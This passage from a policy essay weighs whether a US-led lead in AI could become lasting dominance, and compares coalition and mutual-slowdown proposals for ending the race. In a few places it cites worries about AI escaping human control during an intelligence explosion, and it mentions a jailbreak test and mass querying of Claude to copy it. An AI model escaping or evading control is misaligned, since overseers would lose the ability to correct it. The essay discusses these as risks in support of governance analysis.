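3. The wider lead turns into military or economic superiority.
4. That superiority overcomes nuclear deterrence.
5. The resulting dominance lasts.

Moderate doubts about each premise add up. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole argument only about 33%. Mateusz also separates the claim that AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive advantage from the claim that the United States can get one soon, in the world as it is. The first claim could be true even if the second is false.

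### How large the present lead is

The best public evidence of the gap in AI between the United States and China comes from comparing closed models with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. This comparison gives a rough idea of the gap because the leading American companies keep their best models closed, while a Chinese company makes the best open-weight model.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of open models by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been only 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grew because no better open model appeared over the next month. The best American open model,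 Amazon's Ergo, trailed closed models by 177 days.

China is further behind in cybersecurity, which matters more for military power than most of what such an index measures. In October 2026, *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, found that the best open model, China's GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a slightly smaller gap for two earlier Chinese models, which performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

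The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models four to six months behind the frontier on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with secret ones. One likely reason is that developers can train their models, deliberately or not, on the public questions. If so, public scores make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

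None of these figures covers unreleased models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. American companies could be further ahead than they appear, but Chinese companies may have unreleased models too. The figures also leave out how many copies of a model each side can run. If two countries had equally good models, the one with ten times as many chips to run them on would still have an advantage.

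The figures also measure past progress, which may not match the current lead. Raschka's 93 days is the time since the American frontier was at Kimi's current level, whereas the lead is the time China would need to reach today's American frontier. The two are equal only if both sides improve at the same steady rate. The lead is longer than three months if export controls on chips are slowing Chinese developers, and shorter if copying is speeding them up.

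The first premise is therefore true, but the lead seems to be a matter of months.

### Whether automated research would widen the lead

People who believe a lead in AI can become lasting dominance expect a lead of months to be enough. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* explains that, in their view, whoever started an intelligence explosion first could pull away from everyone else, and AI might even ease chip shortages by designing better chips. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, thinks a few months could then be the difference between roughly human-level AI and AI far beyond it.

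A lead in time is different from a lead in capability. Suppose that two developers follow the same path three months apart. If capability doubles every year, the frontrunner is always about 19% more capable than the laggard. If it doubles every month, the frontrunner is eight times as capable, although its lead is still three months. An intelligence explosion can therefore turn a short lead in time into a very large lead in capability. But if progress later levels off, the laggard reaches the same level three months after the frontrunner. To gain lasting dominance, the frontrunner would have to use its advantage during those months or find a way to stop the laggard from following.

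Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a frontrunner would get far enough ahead to dominate. They imagine AI progress as numbered capability levels. People who want to race seem to assume that at some level AI will dominate everything weaker, including AI from the level just below. But dominance might require being at level 30 when everyone else is at level 15, and an actor can reach every level first without ever having a lead that large.

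A lead in AI may not last, partly because catching up may be easier than leading. If each improvement takes more computing power and data than the last, each one costs the frontrunner more. A follower can save money by distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of a better one. But distillation requires access to the better model, so a developer could prevent it by keeping its best AI for its own research.

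A rival state could still steal the frontrunner's model and erase much of its lead overnight, though it would need chips to run the model and the skill to use and improve it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, the highest of which is enough to keep out the best-resourced state hackers. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and quick fixes over a few months are very unlikely to get them to level four or five. AI may also make computer systems easier to defend, and nobody yet knows whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

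A decisive advantage also requires someone to stay in control of the AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an intelligence explosion makes loss of control more likely, because development is faster and less cautious. Loss of control could therefore prevent any state from gaining the dominance that an intelligence explosion is supposed to provide.

Early evidence shows no sign of a frontrunner pulling away, although Anthropic once told investors that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. Epoch AI put the average lag of open models at about three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026, and Raschka's figure for December 2026 is three months. These measurements use different indexes, so small changes between them mean little. By then AI was writing most of Anthropic's code. Partial automation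 has evidently not been enough to leave followers behind, at least among released models, but full automation of research might be different.

### Turning better AI into military power

Even a very large lead in AI is at first a lead in software. Those who expect dominance believe this lead would soon produce new weapons, coordinated drone swarms, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's forces, and fully automated factories. Aschenbrenner suggests that robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

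Sceptics reply that a leader in AI would still have to build the weapons it needs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and think AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow.

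The political scientist James Fearon makes a related argument about organisations in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Even if AI has a brilliant idea for making drone swarms work, a government must still build factories, choose production methods and make a thousand small policy decisions, then thousands more to turn the finished drones into a working part of an army. The people involved want different things and don't share everything they know. More intelligence does not remove these conflicts, and mathematicians have proved that no method of collective choice can satisfy every reasonable requirement at once. Fearon concludes that the greatest military benefit may go to whichever country best reorganises its arms industry, and that this depends more on a country's government and society than on its AI.

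This is a good reason to expect delays, but a weaker reason to expect that superiority will never come, because a state could hand more and more of these decisions to AI and have fewer people to coordinate. A state that did so recklessly might overtake a more careful one that had better AI.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also become dominant without attacking anyone, simply by growing faster. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines this possibility. Small differences in ordinary growth take a long time to matter. If two equal economies grow at 3% and 2% a year, the faster one is only about 10% larger after ten years. If AI raised those rates to 150% and 100%, the faster economy would multiply by 2.5 each year and the slower one by 2, so the ratio between them would grow by a factor of 1.25 each year. After ten years, the faster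 economy would be 1.25¹⁰, or about 9.3, times as large as the other and would produce about 90% of their combined output.

Two countries with the same technology could grow at such different rates if growth depends on size. Once AI and robots can do most work, a country can spend its output on making more workers, who produce more output, which pays for still more workers. Forethought models this with the equation

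Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − *k*Y₀*t*)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times output, so larger economies grow faster. Take two countries with outputs of 2 and 1, and let *k* be 0.1 per year. They start out growing at 20% and 10%. After four years their outputs are 10 and about 1.7, so the larger country has gone from twice to six times the size of the smaller. The equation can't hold for long, because the larger country's output would become infinite in the fifth year. It describes a period of acceleration before physical limits take over. Forethought also acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

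Trade is the first obstacle to outgrowing everyone else. Countries that trade grow together, so the relevant size is that of the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it tried to grow alone, the countries producing the rest could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output, which the United States and its allies together already have. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable rise could take the United States to about 70%.

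Cutting off trade would also be expensive, since no country makes everything it needs. Forethought imagines that a sudden break might cut everyone's output to a third. A country with more than half of the total would still have more than half, and if its economy was doubling at least once a year, it would soon recover. It might only have to threaten a break, because it could use its strong position to negotiate a trade deal that let it keep pulling ahead.

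Forethought considers the spread of technology a more serious objection. The leader must discover everything for itself, while others can copy, spy, or buy a robot and take it apart. American AI companies would also compete to sell their services abroad. An American AI might tell workers in a German factory how to build better robots, leaving Germany with both the robots and the knowledge of how to make them. Washington could forbid such sales, but that would make its own companies and citizens poorer. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world if it made a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading. A bloc of allies might make that effort against authoritarian rivals, as might a small group that had seized power in the leading country.

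Members of such a bloc might also hesitate because they could be excluded later themselves. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. A shared ideology or binding commitments might reassure them.

A single company would find it much harder to outgrow the rest of the world. Forethought supposes that a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of machines and buildings, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake the rest of the world within nine months, the company's stock would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion. Forethought estimates that soon after AGI such a stock would take about a year to double, although it says in a later note on the page that faster doubling is more plausible after an intelligence explosion in software.

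Economic dominance is still not the same as control. In the ten-year example, the slower economy also grows to about a thousand times its starting size, so it could easily afford a nuclear arsenal.

### Whether nuclear weapons would still protect the loser

A nuclear-armed state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army, so deterrence does not depend on having the larger army or economy. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has a tiny economy and 7% of the population of the United States. Its nuclear weapons still make it quite secure against invasion, and the United States, despite its superiority, has not been able to make North Korea give them up.

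Aschenbrenner believes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage even over nuclear-armed states. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute also says that superintelligence could produce a "wonder weapon" able to overwhelm any enemy system. Fearon argues that AI could end nuclear deterrence only by making possible either a first strike that destroys all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. He thinks neither is likely.

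A first strike has to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at almost the same time. Suppose a state has 100 well-hidden weapons and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 37% chance of destroying them all. Even at 99.9% each, there is about a one in ten chance that at least one survives. The attacker cannot rehearse the whole operation, so it would have little reason to trust its estimates. The defender can also add decoys and hide more weapons.

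The chances are not independent if a cyberattack can disable the whole arsenal through its command system. Fearon proposes disconnecting nuclear systems from outside networks much more rigorously, and protecting the remaining radio links with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. Even a successful cyberattack would probably disable the weapons only for a time, so the attacker would still have to destroy them or overthrow the government.

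A perfect defence would be harder still. Missiles can change course at random, and an AI cannot predict random changes. Even if missiles became useless, a state could smuggle small bombs into the enemy's country or release underwater drones near its ports. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

All of these countermeasures use technology that exists or nearly exists, so a state could start on them before its rival had superintelligence. But they take time, and Fearon accepts that how quickly a state could put them in place would depend on politics and organisation. A government that dismissed superintelligence as science fiction might start too late. Some are also dangerous, because bombs hidden abroad can be lost or stolen, and a missile that accepts no messages after launch cannot be called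 back.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that people can judge whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state, and suggest that we might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders. But he points out that if AI might be capable of anything, racing to get it first makes little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such power. People who expect AI to have almost unlimited powers therefore cannot use that expectation as a simple argument for racing, though Fearon's reply does not show that nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence.

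Even if deterrence survives, it does not protect states without nuclear weapons or nuclear-armed allies. Fearon expects that better targeting and cyberattacks could help a state seize territory that its nuclear-armed opponent did not consider vital. Nuclear weapons also do not prevent a state from falling further behind economically. A winner might therefore dominate much of the world while the other nuclear powers remained independent.

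### Whether dominance would last

A lead in technology disappears if the leader reaches the limits of what is possible and the others catch up. Forethought describes one way a leader could make its advantage permanent, by taking resources in space that nobody owns yet. These resources are vast, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. If a country had 90% of the world's output when large-scale use of space became possible, and took 90% of the solar system's resources, it would keep that share even after everyone had the same technology. But a country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new resources, which would not increase its share, unless being first allowed it to take nearly everything. Other countries that saw this coming would also have good reason to resist.

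A dominant state could instead make its lead last by stopping all other AI programmes, through threats or force. Its government would have to be willing to act while its advantage was greatest. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years but let the monopoly end.

A dominant state could also lose its position from within. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* warns that a state that wins may not remain stable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that even after the first safe AGI, a later and more powerful system could escape control or fall into the wrong hands.

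### How much less than dominance would end a race

Ending a race requires much less than world domination. The leader only has to keep others from building dangerous AI, and can leave their governments and territory alone. But even military superiority may not be enough for that. Mateusz imagines the United States becoming able to win a war against China and its partners, but only with sizable losses, or gaining a stronger negotiating position without being able to dictate the result. Most advocates of racing do not explain what the United States should do in either case.

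Superiority alone may not be enough to enforce even a limited demand. The United States, though far stronger, failed to get North Korea to give up a single weapons programme. Fearon compares conflicts between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The outcome depends at least as much on how much each side cares about the issue as on how strong it is. North Korea's rulers see their weapons as vital to their own survival, so they accepted more risk than the United States would.

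A laggard would go to great lengths to protect its AI programme if it thought that giving it up meant subjection. It would have less reason to do so if the leader credibly promised not to interfere in its affairs and to share the benefits of AI. So the size of the lead needed to make a laggard give up its programme depends on what the leader demands and what it offers in return. A modest lead might be enough if the leader offers good terms, but demanding surrender from a nuclear power would require something close to a decisive strategic advantage.

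The leader also needs to see what others are doing and to stop every project that could become dangerous, including those in countries that were never in the race. Controlling the chip supply may help more with this than a larger army.

### Why belief in dominance matters

Governments act on what they expect, so the prospect of dominance can be dangerous even if dominance is impossible. Karl Mueller, who also wrote for the Perry World House collection, argues that the real consequences of AGI matter less for deterrence than what leaders believe about them. A state that expects to lose everything may consider a preventive attack. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines whether China would expect near-total disempowerment if only the United States had superintelligence. It defines this as the Communist Party losing power or China ceasing to be a great power.

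Such beliefs are hard to correct. Rendall and colleagues note that AI cannot be counted the way planes and missiles can, and that a state may not know that an enemy has already hacked its systems. Two states could therefore both expect to win a war. A state that wrongly feared a disarming strike might be quicker to use its nuclear weapons in a crisis. Mateusz expects that if both sides race for a decisive advantage that neither can get, they will end up in a stand-off like the Cold War, but with more destructive weapons.

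Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show how doubts about dominance affect the decision to race. They use payoffs in which only the order of the numbers matters, first giving them as someone who favours racing might see them and then revising them.

| | Payoff to A, as advocates of racing see it | Payoff to A, revised |
|---|---|---|
| Only A races | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
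| Only B races | 0 | 0 |

The first column is a prisoner's dilemma. In the second, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for racing alone, because a decisive advantage is less likely than it seems, and the payoff when both race, because of the danger. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance. In the second column, A does equally well by racing or holding back if B holds back, and still does better by racing if B races, so a state that cared only about these payoffs would lose nothing by racing.

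Their case therefore depends on what the table leaves out. They argue that cooperation has benefits of its own, which would make mutual restraint better than racing alone. They also note that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory. If so, the payoff when both race could fall below 0, in which case A would do better to hold back even if B races. A's choice can also affect B's. If A races, B may conclude that A wants world domination and that B has to race too.

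A government that shared Fearon's confidence in nuclear deterrence would have less reason to fear coming second. But it would also have to convince its rival. If the rival still believed that the winner would take everything, it would keep racing, and it might treat any reassurance from the frontrunner as a trick to slow it down.

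## A coalition of allied states that leads and sets the terms

The United States and its allies control most of the supply chain for advanced AI chips, and several American writers and companies want to use that control to end the race. The allies would share chips among themselves and deny their rivals both the chips and the machines that make them. They would use that advantage to build a long lead in AI, then offer everyone else a share of the benefits in return for accepting safety rules and giving up any competing project. Supporters expect China to accept once it sees that it cannot win.

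### How the proposal developed

Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for such a coalition in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He compares the leader in superintelligence to the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, which was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks while losing 31 of its own. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because AI would compress decades of weapons research into a few years.

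He does not believe that rivals could agree to stop, because breakout (leaving or cheating on an agreement to gain a lead before the others can respond) would be too easy. The United States and the Soviet Union could safely cut their arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building more would have gained either side little. An agreement to have no warheads would be far less stable, since the first to cheat would have the only ones. A pause in AI has the same weakness if a few months' lead decides everything.

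Aschenbrenner therefore wants the democracies to be about two years ahead. That lead would let them slow down when safety required it, instead of rushing through the intelligence explosion as they would have to with a lead of only two months. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China a promise of noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting safety rules and a ban on spreading dangerous AI. In a companion essay, *The Project*, he describes two groups. A small alliance of democracies would build superintelligence together, as Britain and the United States did with the atomic bomb under a secret wartime pact. A wider group, open to non-democracies, would agree not to build superintelligence and in return would get its benefits and a promise that nobody would use it to attack them.

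In October 2024 Amodei proposed a similar "entente" in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The coalition would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and share the benefits with more and more countries, until its worst adversaries were isolated and preferred to stop competing. He hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the democracies' position after the Cold War.

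In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes that members make three commitments: to regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits, and work together to keep dangerous AI out of the hands of non-members. The shared benefits would compensate members for regulating, and denying chips to non-members would stop them from undercutting the rules. Each member would write common standards into its own law, and international inspectors and other members would check its compliance. A state that broke the rules could lose its membership and its access to chips. O'Keefe does not call for military superiority, and he leaves open whether only democracies could join. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) builds on the same idea with a treaty that would bar states from importing advanced chips unless an international agency had certified their regulation. It adds a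 joint frontier AI project run by the United States and its allies.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) says that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they close the gaps in chip controls and stop Chinese companies from copying American models. Such a lead would give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade. Anthropic also wants democracies to lead because Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations by 2025, and one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are about misuse, though, and are little evidence of whether American companies could control a superintelligence.

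Amodei's position has changed since 2024. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) describes a coalition of sovereign states that share chips, safety rules and medical advances, defend each other, and reject the use of AI for repression. It would start with democracies and ideally grow to include the whole world. Military superiority is now less prominent, although the coalition would still "contain and outcompete" repressive regimes that stayed outside. When he called for a slowdown in September 2026, he still asked for tighter chip controls on China. He told CBS that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down too. A lead would now serve mainly to let the democracies slow down without being overtaken, which was already one of Aschenbrenner's reasons for wanting one.

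| Proposal | Lead it relies on | What outsiders would get | What they would have to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | About two years | Noninterference and peaceful benefits | Safety rules and no superintelligence project |
| O'Keefe | No figure; control of chips | Chips, access to models, development aid | Safety regulation and export controls |
| Anthropic | 12 to 24 months by 2028 | Talks on safety; little else is specified | Cooperation on AI governance |
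| Amodei (2026) | No figure | Chips, trade, mutual defence | Safety rules and no AI-powered repression |

To end a race this way, a coalition must control something that its rival needs and cannot replace. Its members must not defect. Its lead must last until a deal is in force, and its rival must prefer that deal to racing.

### Control of the chips

The allies dominate chip production. O'Keefe reports that they contribute more than 90% of the supply chain's value. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes 90% of advanced AI chips, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC needs to produce them. Anthropic cites an analysis that found Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The comparison leaves out chips on both sides, including those from China's other chipmakers and those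 that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

Aschenbrenner expected chips to matter less. In 2024 he wrote that Chinese AI chips cost only two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance, and that electricity would limit the largest data centres more than chips would. China had an advantage in electricity, since in a decade it had added about as much generating capacity as the United States had in total. But China has struggled to make enough chips, and its leading labs now say a shortage of compute is one of their main constraints. So far, this supports Anthropic's emphasis on chips.

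Some critics fear that export controls push China to build its own chip industry faster. Anthropic replies that China's main chip-production programmes began years before the controls. So the controls did not start China's drive for self-sufficiency, but they could still have strengthened it, since a Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has more reason to buy from Huawei.

The allies have been much less successful at controlling finished chips. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers containing advanced American chips to China. According to American officials and press reports, DeepSeek trained its latest model on chips that the United States had banned from sale to China. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast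 Asian data centres. This was legal because American law restricted the sale of the chips but not their remote use.

A coalition needs only a few reliable members to stop China from making advanced chips. Production depends on every stage of the supply chain, so one country can stop it by withholding a machine that nobody else can build. Blocking China's access to finished chips takes almost everyone's cooperation, because China can buy or rent them from any willing seller or data centre.

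In May 2026 Anthropic asked the US government to close these gaps by tightening controls, including on foreign data centres, and spending more on enforcement. If its account is right, smuggled and rented chips have done much to keep Chinese companies close to the frontier.

Even a complete blockade might not work for ever. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Chip controls could then provide time to reach an agreement, but could not replace one.

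### Whether the members would hold together

Part of such a coalition already exists in Pax Silica, which the United States leads. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, describes it in the Washington Examiner's *America's AI race against China gets a boost* as an "economic security coalition" built around supply chains. But securing supplies is a smaller commitment than building superintelligence together or enforcing common safety rules. In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner expected the American government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028, and a much closer alliance to form as it did.

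Allies also differ in how much they can and will do. Hsia (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, assessed what seven American allies contribute to the United States' strategy on China. Some strengthened it, while others brought modest benefits and sometimes greater risks. A military alliance can leave out an unenthusiastic country, but a chip coalition needs the Netherlands as long as ASML is the only company that makes EUV lithography machines, which are used to produce advanced chips.

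The United States may be the least predictable member. Under President Biden it wrote a chip export rule that sorted countries into three groups (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The rule would have let close allies buy chips almost freely, barred sales to countries under arms embargoes, and restricted sales to a large group in between. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, just before it was due to take effect, and later let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. An ally that has given up its own sales to China may well ask why it should continue to do so when American companies are selling there again.

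Members may also want to build their own frontier AI, which could restart the race inside the coalition. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, recommends offering partners useful AI applications so that they feel less need to control frontier compute themselves. This would also help with a danger O'Keefe sees in sharing benefits, that a country could leave the coalition with the chips and models it was given. A country that only uses AI in American data centres has nothing to take with it. This kind of access is therefore the safest benefit for the coalition to share, but it is also the least attractive to partners, who have to trust that Washington will not cut it off in a future quarrel.

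### Whether the lead would last long enough

Anthropic's target is much longer than the present lead of a few months, but an advantage in compute could extend that lead. Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its controls. If compute quadrupled every year on both sides and capability depended on nothing else, China would reach the present American level after log 11 / log 4 = 1.7 years, or about 21 months, which is within Anthropic's range. If compute grew tenfold every year, the lead would be about one year.

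But capability depends on more than compute. China could concentrate its chips in one project while American companies divided theirs among several, and it could keep learning from American models. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports that Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. However, more compute also lets a developer run more experiments and find better algorithms, and Anthropic expects this to widen the American lead as AI takes over more of the research.

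The lead is still short after four years of controls. Anthropic blames smuggling, rented data centres and copying, and expects the lead to grow once the United States stops them. Another possible explanation is that following is easier than leading, because competitors learn what is possible from every product release. If so, stricter controls would help less than Anthropic hopes.

Strict enforcement could matter a great deal if Chinese companies depend on smuggled and rented chips. Suppose a Chinese company is three months behind and losing those chips halves its speed. After a year it would be nine months of American progress behind, and at half speed it would need 18 months to cover that distance, so the lead would be within Anthropic's range. The halving is only an illustration, and the result also assumes that the Americans keep up their pace.

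The coalition would then have to reach a deal before it lost its lead. Aschenbrenner suggests that it might need to delay development by six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to make its AI safer, which would use up a quarter of a two-year lead. The rest would have to cover negotiations and the first inspections. O'Keefe notes that nuclear inspection methods took decades to evolve. A coalition that began designing an agreement only once it was clearly winning would probably run out of time.

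### Whether Beijing would accept the offer

A rival will accept a deal only if it trusts the other side to honour it. Suppose that Beijing values winning the race at 100, losing it at 0 and a deal that Washington keeps at 50. If Beijing sees an 80% chance that Washington would keep the deal, the deal is worth 40, so Beijing should accept when its chance of winning is below 40%. If it sees only a 10% chance, the deal is worth 5, and Beijing should keep racing even with a 6% chance of winning. The risk of a catastrophe would make a deal more attractive, and the possibility of sabotaging the leader would make it less so.

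A longer lead reduces China's chance of winning, which is why supporters of the strategy think it would persuade China to negotiate. But it may also make American promises less believable, because a country that could overpower everyone else would no longer need to keep them. Aschenbrenner promises noninterference without explaining what would hold the United States to it. O'Keefe wants formal procedures that restrain the most powerful members, and these could help if they were in place before the lead became overwhelming. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might itself let countries make binding commitments, though nobody has shown how this would work between nuclear powers.

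Whether China would agree also depends on what the coalition offers. Aschenbrenner would leave the Communist Party in charge of China. Amodei's coalition would require members to reject AI-powered repression, which Anthropic accuses the Party of already practising in Xinjiang. There are good moral reasons for that condition, but it makes an agreement harder, since the Party might see it as a demand to give up part of its control over the country. In its paper, Anthropic says much more about how to gain leverage over Beijing than about what Beijing would receive.

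Many Chinese commentators see the strategy as an attempt to contain China. *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), which the Russian state outlet Sputnik took from China's *Global Times*, quotes several responses to Amodei's September call for a slowdown. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said of the American companies that "they all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the talk of uncontrollable AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming edge. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, thought Americans assumed other countries would treat them as they would treat other countries.

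The *Global Times* is a state newspaper, and these commentators had every reason to criticise controls that hurt Chinese companies. Their suspicion that American companies would not really slow down is a guess. But they are right that Amodei combined his call for restraint with a request for measures to hold China back. Only four months earlier, while Trump was visiting China, Anthropic had published a plan to lengthen the American lead. Anthropic says it has no quarrel with the Chinese people and supports safety talks with Chinese experts, but argues that such talks have the best chance when the United States is far ahead. Beijing, however, may see an offer to talk after it has fallen far behind as close to a demand to surrender.

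China can also make its own offer to the rest of the world. The same article quotes a JPMorgan analysis which found that the open models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came close to the best American models while being free to download and much cheaper to run. A country that is happy with these models has less reason to accept the coalition's rules. O'Keefe foresaw this problem in 2024 and concluded that the coalition would have to be generous, and that poorer countries should help decide what it offered them.

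### The danger of provoking a war or losing control

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the reasons for racing are also reasons not to race. They accept for the sake of argument that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, that governments understand this, and that governments want above all to survive. The Chinese government would then see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack before the project was finished. Amodei's talk of "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991" would add to its fears.

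According to Katzke and Futerman, the United States could avoid a serious risk of war in only three cases: if Beijing did not understand what superintelligence meant, if the project stayed secret, or if Beijing thought it would probably win. None of these would hold for a coalition with a public lead of two years. Chinese officials already discuss superintelligence, the data centres would be hard to hide, and such a long lead is meant to convince Beijing that it cannot win.

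Better security does not solve the problem, because China has more reason to use force if its spies cannot steal the coalition's research. If they can steal it, China keeps up and the lead disappears. Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive advantage would probably require extremely rapid progress, because other states would otherwise have time to respond. Rapid progress also makes loss of control more likely, because methods that work on one generation of AI may fail on the next.

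Aschenbrenner wants to offer China a deal partly to prevent "last-ditch military attempts" to sabotage the Western project. But he would make the offer only once an American victory was clear, when Beijing would have the strongest reason to strike. An earlier offer would be safer, but the coalition would have less leverage and China might still hope to win.

Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner seems to take for granted that China would not start a preventive war, and that the United States could then either intimidate Beijing into accepting its rules or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government with acceptable losses. The first assumption is more plausible than the second. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would attack a nuclear power over a technology that many officials still consider science fiction. But they think an attack would become more likely if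 a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion, and they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

Aschenbrenner also assumes that the United States would care enough about safety to insist on an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues doubt this because the Trump administration has said it wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern for alignment. In 2026 Amodei welcomed an executive order as a step towards a greater role for government in AI. That is some evidence of change, but regulating American companies is a much smaller step than giving up part of a military advantage for the sake of safety.

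In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the strategy "fundamentally flawed and against US national security interests". His main argument is that AI developers are much closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so the winner would have no more control over the result than the loser. Supporters of the entente can reply that a long lead would give the democracies time to solve that problem. Whether it would depends on how hard alignment is. A two-year lead could be enough if researchers need one more year, but if they need twenty, the coalition would have to stop development and persuade everyone else to stop as well.

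Advocating the strategy could itself make matters worse. *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024) argues that describing superintelligence as a national security contest helps to create the dangerous world that Aschenbrenner says he is only predicting. The Chinese reaction in September gives this some support, since Beijing treated even a proposal to slow down as part of the contest. But a government could also notice the military uses of AI on its own, and the Chinese army was already preparing for AI-driven warfare.

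These objections apply mainly to a coalition that tries to build superintelligence first and use it to dominate. Katzke and Futerman note that the United States could keep a general technological advantage over China without racing to superintelligence. O'Keefe's coalition could do the same by controlling chips, regulating its own developers and admitting any country that followed the rules. This approach would give Beijing less reason to strike first, but the coalition would also have less to threaten Beijing with, so its success would depend much more on whether Beijing wanted what it offered.

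## An agreement between the leading rivals to slow down together

A coalition that excludes China must stay ahead of China for as long as the danger lasts. If China were a founding member, the United States would no longer have a rival it had to beat. Most frontier AI development takes place in these two countries, so an agreement between them would remove each side's main reason to hurry.

Such an agreement would also remove the safety margin that a lead provides. Two equal partners cannot miss some cheating, as a coalition with a two-year lead could, so each needs verification, meaning ways to check that the other is keeping the agreement without having to trust it. In the earlier example with a 5% risk of losing control, a side that races alone gets 5, both get 0 if they pause, and both get −4.5 if they race. If one side secretly breaks the pause, and the other finds out with probability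 *d* and starts racing too, the cheat's expected payoff is 5(1 − *d*) − 4.5*d*. This is less than the 0 it would get by keeping the pause once *d* is above about 53%. Good verification can therefore make a pause stable even in a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, it only has to reassure each side that the other has paused. In both cases, it must detect cheating early enough for the honest side to catch up.

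### Plan A

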